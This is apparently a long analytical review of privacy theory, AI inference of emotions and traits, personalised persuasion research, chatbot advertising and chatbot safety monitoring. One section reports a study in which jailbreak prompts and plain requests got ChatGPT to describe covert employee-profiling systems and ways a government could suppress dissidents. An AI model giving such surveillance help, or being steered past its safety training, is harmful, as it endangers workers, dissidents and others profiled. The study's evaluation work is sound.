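The classic control account of privacy is too broad, since it counts every blush that a colleague notices as a violation. Leonhard Menges, one of the defenders who have refined it, asks whether the person is the right kind of source of any flow of information. On that view, a thief who steals a diary without reading it has not yet violated its owner's privacy, because no information has flowed. The restricted access account misses too many violations, because it lets an employer make almost any monitoring acceptable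 by authorising it.

Only contextual integrity can excuse the colleague and still condemn the manager, but whether it does depends on how one applies it. In Nissenbaum's method, one first compares a new practice with the established one and notes any departure, then considers whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting at least as well. Critics such as the philosopher Ibo van de Poel object that this favours whatever is already established. If a company has scored its staff for ten years, scoring may have become the norm. A defender can reply that the purposes of work haven't changed and still count against the policy, but people disagree about what those purposes are.

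Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) also object in *What's Privacy Good for?* that contextual integrity leaves out information that systems infer from other data. This seems too strong, because "probably depressed" is a meaningful statement with a subject, a sender and a recipient, even if a model inferred it. We can therefore use the theory to assess whether a chatbot company should share it with an advertiser. The theory is less useful for judging the inference itself, which happens before any information is shared.

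Gajavalli and colleagues propose defining privacy as protection from the harms of using personal data. They asked 400 students what would happen if AI inferred characteristics such as their personality and emotional state, then used those inferences to predict who would drop out of a course or to recommend job candidates. When the AI used demographic or personality data, participants expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less inclined to see the data as inherently private. This suggests that asking people whether their personality is "private" may miss most of what worries them. But a definition based on harm would not easily cover an employer who secretly read employees' moods out of curiosity and never acted on them.

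### What perfect emotion recognition would take away

Prégent asks what people would lose if emotion recognition made no errors, had no biases and worked in every culture. Improving the technology couldn't resolve any objection that applied even then.

One account of emotional privacy distinguishes losing control of a particular piece of information from losing the ability to control what one reveals. In its example, a man named Daniel whispers a secret to a friend in a café. The friend repeats it aloud to check that he heard correctly, and a stranger overhears. Daniel has lost control of that secret, but he can still lower his voice or move to another table. On another visit, someone drugs his drink and he starts blurting out secrets, no longer able to control what he reveals.

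For Prégent, an ordinary blush is like the overheard remark. The person who blushes loses what Prégent calls actual emotional privacy, meaning control over what they express at that moment. Perfect emotion recognition would be more like the drug, because it would detect the feeling behind any expression someone put on. That person would lose standing emotional privacy, the ability to manage what their expressions reveal. Prégent holds that the moral right to emotional privacy is violated only when this ability is defeated, so a friend who notices a blush does nothing wrong. Stronger reasons can outweigh the right.

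She tests this account on three scenarios. In the first, Alfred wears glasses and a watch that track his emotions so that he can manage his stress. At dinner with friends, the system detects sexual desire whenever a friend's spouse speaks, and two other guests see his phone display "arousal spike (87%)". Alfred has done nothing wrong, but his friends may now want an explanation for a feeling that he could otherwise have let pass. Under contextual integrity, the leak of this data from self-care into friendship would raise a concern, but friends have no settled rules for such readings.

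Prégent concludes that the device defeated Alfred's ability to manage what he expresses. The details of the case suggest a simpler explanation, that the notification caused the harm. If the watch had shown the reading only to Alfred, he could still have kept a straight face, and his friends would have learned nothing. Prégent herself recommends replacing such notifications with private charts that the wearer opens on purpose. An access account can therefore explain this case nearly as well as hers.

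Marie's case supports Prégent's account better. Marie is a senior surgeon in the middle of a bitter custody dispute, and her hospital uses emotion monitors to check that staff are fit to operate. The message "not emotionally ready to proceed" appears on a screen in front of her colleagues. The system temporarily stops her from signing orders before operations, and a coordinator books her a well-being talk. Her colleagues, who knew her as unshakeable, begin to see her calm as an act.

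On a restricted-access account, the monitors do not violate privacy, because the hospital introduced them by due process. They may also be acceptable under contextual integrity once they are part of hospital routine. Under the moral version of Menges's account, privacy depends on whether a flow of information expresses a person's deepest and most stable desires. Marie wants her patients to be safe, so the monitors might be acceptable on this account as well. But Marie has lost the ability to be a surgeon at work and a divorcing parent elsewhere, and all three accounts could fail to capture that loss.

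Patients also have a stake in this, and Prégent accepts that a hospital may have good reason to check on its surgeons. She thinks the check should be confidential unless the hospital can show that safety requires more. There is also reason to doubt the alert in her scenario, where Marie had been looking forward to surgery because it would clear her head. Software could identify her distress correctly and still be wrong about whether she can operate.

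In the third scenario, a teenager dies in a knife attack and the interior minister apologises on television. Viewers point their phones at her and read "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons, and the apology calms no one. Prégent argues from this case that emotional privacy also serves society, because public expressions of feeling help contain anger and keep people united.

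One objection is that citizens are entitled to know whether their leaders are sincere. Prégent replies that an apology can have value even if the speaker doesn't feel remorse. Doctors and police officers who bring terrible news to one family after another can't feel fresh grief each time, and their words still have value. This reply is persuasive for a minister who speaks for the state, since her apology commits the government whatever she feels, but less persuasive for a politician apologising for his own misconduct, whose remorse may be exactly what voters want to judge. Prégent also concedes that, in practice, such apologies might always be tested for sincerity if every phone could do it.

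Her view of consent follows from the same concern for social life. A traveller might validly agree to emotion analysis at an airport checkpoint in return for faster screening, because little there depends on how people express their feelings. Alfred's agreement with the maker of his watch is not enough on its own, because friendship depends on people being able to keep some feelings to themselves. Even the traveller may feel some pressure to agree if he has a flight to catch.

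The main weakness of the thesis is that it concerns a technology that doesn't exist and, as Prégent acknowledges, may never exist. She argues that her account also applies to imperfect systems if they make people's feelings easier to read. It may apply even more widely, because Marie's colleagues saw a verdict on a screen, not her feelings, and a false verdict would have undermined her composure just as much if they had believed it. Software could therefore have many of the effects Prégent fears once people trust it, whether or not it works.

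### Inferences from people's own phones

Two studies from 2026 showed people what AI could infer from their own data. For the larger one, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See, and 465 Americans were paid $15 each to install it. The app asked for access to their contacts, location, photos and calendar, and on iPhones, their reminders. It uploaded at most ten photos per person. Two open models from 2024 analysed the data and proposed inferences, and a further step chose five that seemed likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants then rated each one.

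They rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 3.6% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues regard these figures as a lower limit on what companies could achieve, because their study used few photos and under three minutes of computing per person. They are probably right about companies, but the program chose its most promising inferences, and the ones it discarded may well have been less accurate.

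The figures also provide little evidence about mental states, because most of the inferences concerned people's circumstances. About a quarter dealt with location and 17.4% with finances. Of the 2,325 inferences, 8.5% (roughly 200) were about medical conditions and 2.6% (roughly 60) were about mental health. Some of these health inferences were alarmingly specific. The app correctly told one participant that they had a history of ADHD and named the drug they were taking for it. The 48.8% is an average over all topics, so it doesn't show how often the health inferences were right.

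Many inferences were also about people who had never installed the app. Family members or relationships appeared in 9.6% and children in 2.2%. Another 23.9% were about the user "or someone close to them", such as one linking "you or someone close to you" to trauma and memory loss. Such a statement can invade the privacy of a relative who never consented. It is also more likely to be true than a statement about one person, so the wording probably raised the accuracy figures.

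The model often made mistakes by applying a generalisation about a group to one person. Wrong inferences about income made up a third of the inaccuracies, for example when the model inferred that someone was prosperous because their area was. People earning under $25,000 a year made up 28.7% of the sample, compared with 8.2% of the US population, so this error may have been unusually common. In another 11.9% of the inaccuracies, the model attributed a correct fact to the wrong person. For example, it inferred from photos that one user had a personal connection to a horse, but the person beside the horse was the user's daughter.

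Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some feared the consequences of an error. One participant, who had little money, didn't want to seem rich to the tax authorities or a burglar. Others were happy to seem richer than they were. When an accurate inference made participants uncomfortable, it was usually because the information was sensitive.

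Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to each kind of data. Comfort fell for all four kinds, most for photos and least for contacts, which few had wanted to share even before using the app. 52% said they would change how they grant permissions in future, and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable with sharing.

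Participants gave these answers right after half an hour in a privacy study, so the answers do not show which permissions they granted later. The study had no comparison group, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. About half of the eligible recruits never took part, perhaps including some of the most cautious, but those who did scored about the same as people in earlier studies on a standard measure of privacy concern.

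Radway and colleagues propose that phones should explain the risks of sharing data when an app asks for it. Apple already requires apps to give a reason for each request, but the reasons mostly describe benefits, and Android doesn't require one. A request for location could warn that the app will probably be able to work out where the user lives and works. They also want phones to log which individual photos an app opens. Apple's current log shows only that the app used the photo library. They also propose that phones scan new data themselves and warn the user about, say, a photo of a medical bill. Companies that provide AI models should also forbid using them for privacy-invasive inferences.

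The warning about location would be the easiest to introduce, and it addresses the gap in consent that Solow-Niederman describes. But neither Apple nor Google can see what app owners do with data on their own servers, so the warning could inform users but not restrain app owners. Scanning new photos has a different drawback, because the phone would have to make sensitive inferences itself to warn users about them. That is acceptable only if the results stay on the device.

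### Inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues ran a smaller, more detailed study with the tool that produced the sick-leave example. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored what it had inferred from their exported chats, then rated about twelve inferences each, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of these because they stood out. The tool supplied the other half by picking the remaining inference that it scored as most sensitive in each category.

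Most participants were more curious than upset. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 4.33 for interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, who had cared for someone while taking demanding courses, read a remark about her perseverance under strain. It brought back the struggle and made her realise how much she had shared with OpenAI.

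People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. These got an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that people had expected. This fits Rumbold and Wilson's view that people haven't given up their claim to information they didn't know they were revealing.

Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but 15 of the accurate ones made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. Another 22, all inaccurate, also made them uncomfortable. In one case, a participant pasted in a job advertisement and the tool took details from it as facts about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. Misrepresentation was therefore at least as common a source of discomfort as exposure, and an account of privacy limited to true facts would overlook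 it.

A study of 18 people can show what kinds of objection exist, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from about 55% to 91% of users, and this sample wasn't random. The participants were mostly young, very familiar with AI and willing to spend 90 minutes looking at their own chats. The tool shows what a model could infer, but not what OpenAI infers or keeps.

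The two studies also can't settle whether an inference violates someone's privacy, because whether people mind an inference doesn't determine whether it wrongs them. But contextual integrity depends on which flows of information people consider appropriate, and the participants' answers on that were fairly clear. Their average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. Participants with strong privacy concerns were also moderately comfortable with the chatbot company, which they had chosen to deal with. They were warier of sharing inferences about their relationships than about their interests. Several worried that advertisers would exploit their weak points, such as a health condition or trouble managing their time.

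## Misuse for manipulation, profit and retaliation

Misuse means using an inference against the interests of the person it describes or for a purpose she would not accept. The people who feared that advertisers would exploit their weak points were worried about this. An inference can be misused even if it is accurate and the person agreed to it, and accurate inferences are usually more useful to someone who wants to misuse them.

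The definition has two parts because either can apply without the other. A gambler may happily accept personalised betting offers that ruin him. A charity might infer from a man's posts that he is lonely and use this to get a donation from him for a cause he supports. This may do him no harm, but he would probably object if he knew.

The second part needs a limit, because a fraudster wouldn't accept his bank's use of inferences to catch him, and the exhausted pilot from the previous section would rather keep flying. An objection should count only if it is reasonable given what is at stake for others.

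### Persuasion, manipulation and weakness

Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses their judgement, usually without their noticing. A pharmacy that tells a feverish woman it can deliver medicine within the hour is persuading her. If the pharmacy inferred that she feels pressure at work and hinted that her colleagues resent people who stay at home, it would be manipulating her.

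Exploiting a weakness means using a state or trait that makes someone less able to judge or resist an offer, such as panic, grief or a gambling habit. It doesn't require secrecy, since a lender who openly offers a desperate man a ruinous loan still exploits him.

The best-known experiment in this field is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. They wrote that tailoring messages to people's psychology could help them lead healthier lives or covertly exploit weaknesses in their character. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* takes the stricter view that matching a message to someone's personality without their awareness or control is arguably manipulative in itself.

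An advertisement timed to a low mood is a borderline case. Suppose a chatbot infers from a woman's late-night messages that she feels low, and a dessert company pays to reach people at such moments. The dessert costs little and she may enjoy it, and people have long bought themselves treats after a bad day. But the company chose the moment because it expected her to resist less, and she doesn't know that. Few people would defend the same timing for a high-interest loan or object to it for a counselling service, so the timing alone doesn't determine whether an advertisement is acceptable.

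One possible test of manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and this made no significant difference to the effect of matching advertisements to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for pop-up warnings about political messages. By that test, these results make personality matching look fairly innocent, but they could equally mean that people can't defend themselves even when they know what is happening.

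A better test is whether she would accept the influence if she knew how the company had chosen the moment. The company could ask her in advance, and if it is reluctant to do so, it probably expects her to refuse.

### Two early scandals

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document that two Facebook executives had prepared for a large Australian bank. According to the newspaper, the executives wrote that Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and when they needed a confidence boost. The document covered 6.4 million young people, including high school students.

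Facebook called the report misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through its usual review. In April 2025 a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information about teenagers with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said her testimony was full of false claims. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the document suggests that two employees expected a bank to be interested.

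Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people installed his personality quiz, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Cambridge Analytica boasted that it could use personality profiles built from such data to change how people voted.

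The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, seized the company's servers and reported her final conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that its claim to hold more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans was probably exaggerated. Its models had some success with people whose data were used to build them, but she thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff doubted that its methods worked as well as it told clients.

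The Commissioner examined the models' accuracy but didn't test whether the resulting advertisements changed any votes. Even if they didn't, this was misuse under the second part of the definition, because neither the people who took a personality quiz nor their friends who never saw it had agreed to help a political campaign.

### Matching advertisements to personality

Many people concluded from the scandal that anyone who knows a person's psychology can persuade them far more effectively. The strongest evidence at the time came from a 2017 study by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, which ran three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked pages that earlier data linked to a trait. In the first experiment, they advertised a beauty retailer to introverted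 and extraverted women, with different advertisements for each group. Women were about 50% more likely to buy something after seeing an advertisement that matched their personality than one that didn't. In the other two experiments, for a crossword app and a puzzle game, matching increased clicks by up to 40%.

These effects are large in relative terms, but purchases were very rare. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases. If half of the women saw matching advertisements, matching would have produced about 80 extra purchases among more than 1.5 million people. That increase might be worthwhile for a retailer, but it is far from controlling people's minds.

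Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, questioned whether matching caused even this difference. Facebook looks for the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond to an advertisement, rather than selecting them at random, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience may reach different kinds of people. The original researchers replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may well be right, but only random assignment could have ruled out this explanation.

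A 2024 study by Matz, Teeny and colleagues used more controlled conditions. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote messages about products, exercise and climate policy for people with particular traits or values. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

The last experiment, which came closest to what a company might do, compared a generic advertisement with one ChatGPT wrote to fit each participant's most pronounced trait. People who saw the personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw the generic one. When each participant rated both versions, the difference was $58. For a pair of Nike sneakers, personalisation had no significant effect on ratings or the price people would pay.

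Nobody in these experiments bought anything. Matching also had weaker effects on the amounts people said they would pay than on their ratings of the messages. In the one experiment where each person saw a single version of each message, matched messages got better ratings but had no significant effect on those amounts.

The researchers also knew their participants' personalities better than most advertisers could. They used questionnaire scores, which correlated at 0.88 on average with the same people's scores months later. If a company instead used inferred scores with a correlation of 0.40, and matching worked only through people's actual traits, it would get a bit less than half the benefit.

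Political advertisements show a similar pattern. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used ten real advertisements that Facebook had shown to British users. A language model estimated how much each would appeal to people high in openness. In two samples, of 440 and 804 people, participants found an advertisement more persuasive when it matched their openness. However, people can find a political advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

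### Personal information in arguments

In a conversation, an AI system can respond to objections, which gives it more opportunities to use what it knows about someone. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 participants. Each debated a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another person or GPT-4. Half of these opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

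When GPT-4 had participants' personal information, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Human opponents did not benefit significantly from the same information.

Those figures include any advantage GPT-4 had over people even without personalisation, though they are often taken to measure the effect of personalisation alone. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but the researchers corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* published in September 2026. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%), so the study is compatible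 with both no benefit from personalisation and a very large one.

The misreading has continued since the correction. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared in October, describes the 81.2% figure as the gain from personalisation and cites it as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

There is no consensus that personalising AI-written messages makes them more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for individual participants from their demographic and political details. The tailored messages changed opinions, but no more than generic ones did. Giving the model more details about each person didn't help. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that this doesn't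 rule out effective personalisation, since they had tested one model and one way of prompting it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They put the user's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and demographic details, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that user.

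On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences and listen sympathetically, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

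Skilled human persuaders didn't benefit from a personal approach either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked human persuaders, including champion debaters, which strategies they had used. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, so they may have used the personal approach with people who were harder to convince.

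### Why the results differ

The studies use different comparisons to measure the effect of personalised messages. The 2017 beauty campaign compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, which may do worse than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested matched, mismatched and generic appeals for donations. Mismatched appeals, written for a different kind of person, did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, but matched appeals did better than generic ones in only one. Some of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore arise because mismatched messages are less effective than generic ones.

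Errors in the underlying profiles also reduce the gains from matching, because a mismatched message can do worse than a generic one. In a hypothetical example, a correctly matched message raises donations by 30 cents per person compared with a generic one, and a mismatched message lowers them by 30 cents. A charity that matches 63% of people correctly, which is about what a correlation of 0.40 allows, gains 0.63 × 30 − 0.37 × 30, or about 8 cents per person. This is roughly a quarter of the gain from perfect profiles.

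People can prefer one advertisement to another without being more likely to act on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. The variations affected how much people trusted the chatbot but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

The subject of the message probably matters too. Readers already know most of what there is to say about a phone or a weekend in Rome, so an advertisement's tone accounts for much of its appeal. On political issues, a model can supply dozens of facts that many people haven't heard. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. That left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more than in Hackenburg and colleagues' longer conversations.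 This is a guess, since neither study varied message length and personal information together.

Sample size accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two conditions that isolate the effect of personal information, too few to tell a small benefit from a large one. The 2025 experiments were big enough to detect an effect of less than half a point. Few researchers have tested the question, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

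The large experiments have an important limitation, because even the models without personal information read everything that participants wrote over an average of seven turns and could respond to their doubts. The 0.43 points therefore measure only how much a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. An AI's total gain from understanding the person it is talking to could be considerably larger.

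These experiments also didn't test the uses that people fear most. The researchers personalised messages to volunteers by traits, values, opinions or demographics. They didn't look for people in debt or despair and offer them something harmful, which would be hard to do ethically. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that a personality profile makes political arguments much stronger, but they are little help in judging how well a loan company could exploit someone's panic.

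### Advertising in chatbots

Even a small improvement in persuasion is valuable to a company that can apply it to enough people. OpenAI reported in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, and announced a new visual format for advertisements and better tools for measuring their results.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans see advertisements based on the topic of their current conversation, not on their past chats or saved memories. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI chooses these advertisements by using a language model to interpret the user's intent over several turns and then running an auction among advertisers.

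Intentions are mental states, so advertising based on inferred intentions is already a commercial use of mental-state inference. In most cases it seems harmless. Someone who asks about hotels in Rome probably intends to travel, and a hotel advertisement may help. The model's task becomes more delicate when someone asks how to get through the month on $40, because the conversation shows both that she needs money and that there is reason to protect her from lenders.

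Advertisers can also target people using information they already hold. *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts how the news site 404 Media bought advertisements in ChatGPT in October 2026 to see how targeting worked. 404 Media found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI compares with its own users. OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before advertisements can be aimed at it. This minimum stops an advertiser from singling out one person, but a company can still reach a large group of people whom it has already profiled elsewhere.

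In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect that December, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Meta said that it would not use conversations about religion, health, political views or sexual orientation to target advertisements. Loneliness, stress and money worries are not on the list, though a company could exploit them just as easily.

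A company could exploit people's emotions without intending to. Suppose people buy more when they feel low, and a company trains its advertising system to maximise purchases. The system could learn to show more advertisements after messages typical of people who feel low, even if no engineer defined "low mood" or asked the system to look for it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's or Meta's system does this. But a promise not to target people by their emotions would not rule it out unless the company also checked when vulnerable people see advertisements and what they buy.

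OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an advertisement can talk to an AI agent that the advertiser pays for. Conversation may increase persuasion more than a personality profile would. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Those conversations were about politics, so the figures may not apply to shopping.

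A sponsored agent could also ask customers about their budget and preferences. Many would welcome a few such questions, as they would from a good shop assistant, but the answers could also show how much someone is willing to pay, how urgently she needs the product and which worries would make her buy. Peters, Cerf and Matz's chatbot collected better evidence about people's personalities without making the conversation less pleasant, so a customer may not notice when an agent starts using helpful questions to assess her.

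### Patents on reading emotion

Companies also patent ways of inferring emotions that they may never use. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a system by developers at Meta that would record people's speech, transcribe it, and analyse their tone, pace, pauses and breathing as well as their words. Breathing and pauses are hard to control, so such a system might detect feelings the speaker was trying to hide. It might also mistake the effects of a cold or of climbing stairs for anxiety.

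A patent doesn't show that a product exists or would work. Companies apply for many patents to block competitors or keep their options open. In 2021 Spotify obtained a patent on choosing music based partly on the emotional state detected in a user's voice. After protests from musicians and human rights groups, the company said it had never used the technology in a product and had no plans to do so.

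Patents are useful evidence of what a company's engineers consider possible and perhaps profitable, but weak evidence of what happens to users today. For now, the documented practice is that companies choose advertisements based on what people type to their chatbots.

### Retaliation and control

Advertisers usually profile people to get something from them, but an employer or government may do it to stop them from, for example, organising a union, filing a complaint or joining a protest. An LLM could make such profiling easier by reading people's messages and by helping someone without much technical skill build a system that reads them.

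Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, examined how readily ChatGPT gives the second kind of help. Between March and May 2026 they sent it 110 requests related to surveillance. Half were worded plainly, and the rest used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The requests covered seven areas, including identifying and profiling individuals, inferring sensitive characteristics, writing surveillance software and planning automated monitoring.

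ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreak requests. When the researchers repeated the 22 unsuccessful plain requests with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, it helped with eight of them. It gave substantive help with 11 of the 16 plain and jailbreak requests to infer sensitive characteristics such as health conditions, political beliefs or financial distress.

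When asked plainly for a product that would secretly profile a company's employees, ChatGPT added disclaimers about privacy law but described a system for estimating who was likely to resign, who was burnt out, who agreed with management and who might file a formal complaint. In another case, it refused to help identify and suppress political dissidents but then described in general terms how a government could do so.

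These numbers don't measure how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general. The researchers developed their requests by trial and error and chose them to cover many situations, so another set could give a much higher or lower rate. Apart from the repeats, they sent each request only once. One person judged the answers, although two AI models agreed with that person's judgements 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. OpenAI may also have changed the model since then.

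Hussain and Vincent didn't build any of the systems that ChatGPT described. They acknowledge that much of the information is probably available elsewhere, but argue that the danger is that ChatGPT can collect it and adapt it to a particular purpose in one conversation. This is plausible, especially for a small employer or a local official without technical staff. But they didn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so the study can't show how much difference ChatGPT's help would make.

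Some people have already tried to use ChatGPT in this way. Hussain and Vincent cite a February 2025 OpenAI report on accounts that OpenAI linked to China and banned. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug software for monitoring social media, meant to identify human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. AI companies' usage policies forbid much of this, but companies can only enforce them against the uses they detect.

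Predicting a complaint is especially useful for retaliation because the employer can act first. Many laws protect workers who have complained, but a manager with a list of likely complainers can give them worse shifts or let their contracts expire before they complain. A worker on the list would have trouble proving retaliation for a complaint she hadn't made, and might never learn that the list existed.

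Because few employees file complaints, most people on such a list would probably be there by mistake, like most of the workers in the opening section who were flagged for logging off early. An honest employer has some reason to correct such mistakes because it doesn't want to lose good staff, but an employer who wants to prevent complaints has much less reason to do so. If employees believe that the software can identify troublemakers, cutting the shifts of someone wrongly flagged will frighten them as much as cutting the shifts of someone correctly flagged. Inaccuracy therefore offers little protection against intimidation, although it does limit what a manipulator can achieve.

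## Detecting suicidal or violent intent in private messages

A chatbot company may be the only one that knows a user is considering suicide or killing someone else. If its software misses the signs, or its staff see them and do nothing, someone may die. But a police visit to a person who meant no harm can also be fatal, and people who hear about such visits may stop telling anyone how they feel.

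Some users write outright that they want to die or to hurt someone. The company still has to infer whether they mean it, because the same sentence could come from someone with a plan, a novelist, or a woman quoting a message she has received. Other users never mention a plan and only ask for help with a task that could be part of one.

### From a message to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be dangerous. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools scan what people write and how they behave. When a tool flags a conversation, trained staff read it with the surrounding messages and look for any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If investigators see an imminent and credible risk to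 other people, OpenAI tells the police.

ChatGPT is the first to respond to users who may harm themselves. It gives them local crisis resources, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if the software and human reviewers both detect signs of acute distress, but the parents can't read the conversation. Adults can name a trusted contact to receive similar notices. OpenAI doesn't report users to the police for threatening only themselves, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

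OpenAI has been adding measures that go further than giving users a hotline number but stop short of reporting them to the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety*. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that if this happened repeatedly, the company might suspend the user's account.

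A single message often doesn't show whether someone intends to harm themselves or others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a specially trained model writes when it detects a serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in later chats, so a question that looks harmless on its own may get a more cautious answer because of what the user wrote earlier. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

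In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The company didn't publish the underlying rates, so an improvement of about 39% could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 83%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which OpenAI describes as generally accurate, but the average doesn't show how many contained a serious mistake, such as treating the plot of a short story as the user's own plan. Such a mistake would make every later message look more suspicious until the summary expired.

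### How many people are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common such conversations are. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* (2025) put the numbers at 560,000 and 1.2 million people. With today's 1.2 billion users, the same shares would be 840,000 and 1.8 million.

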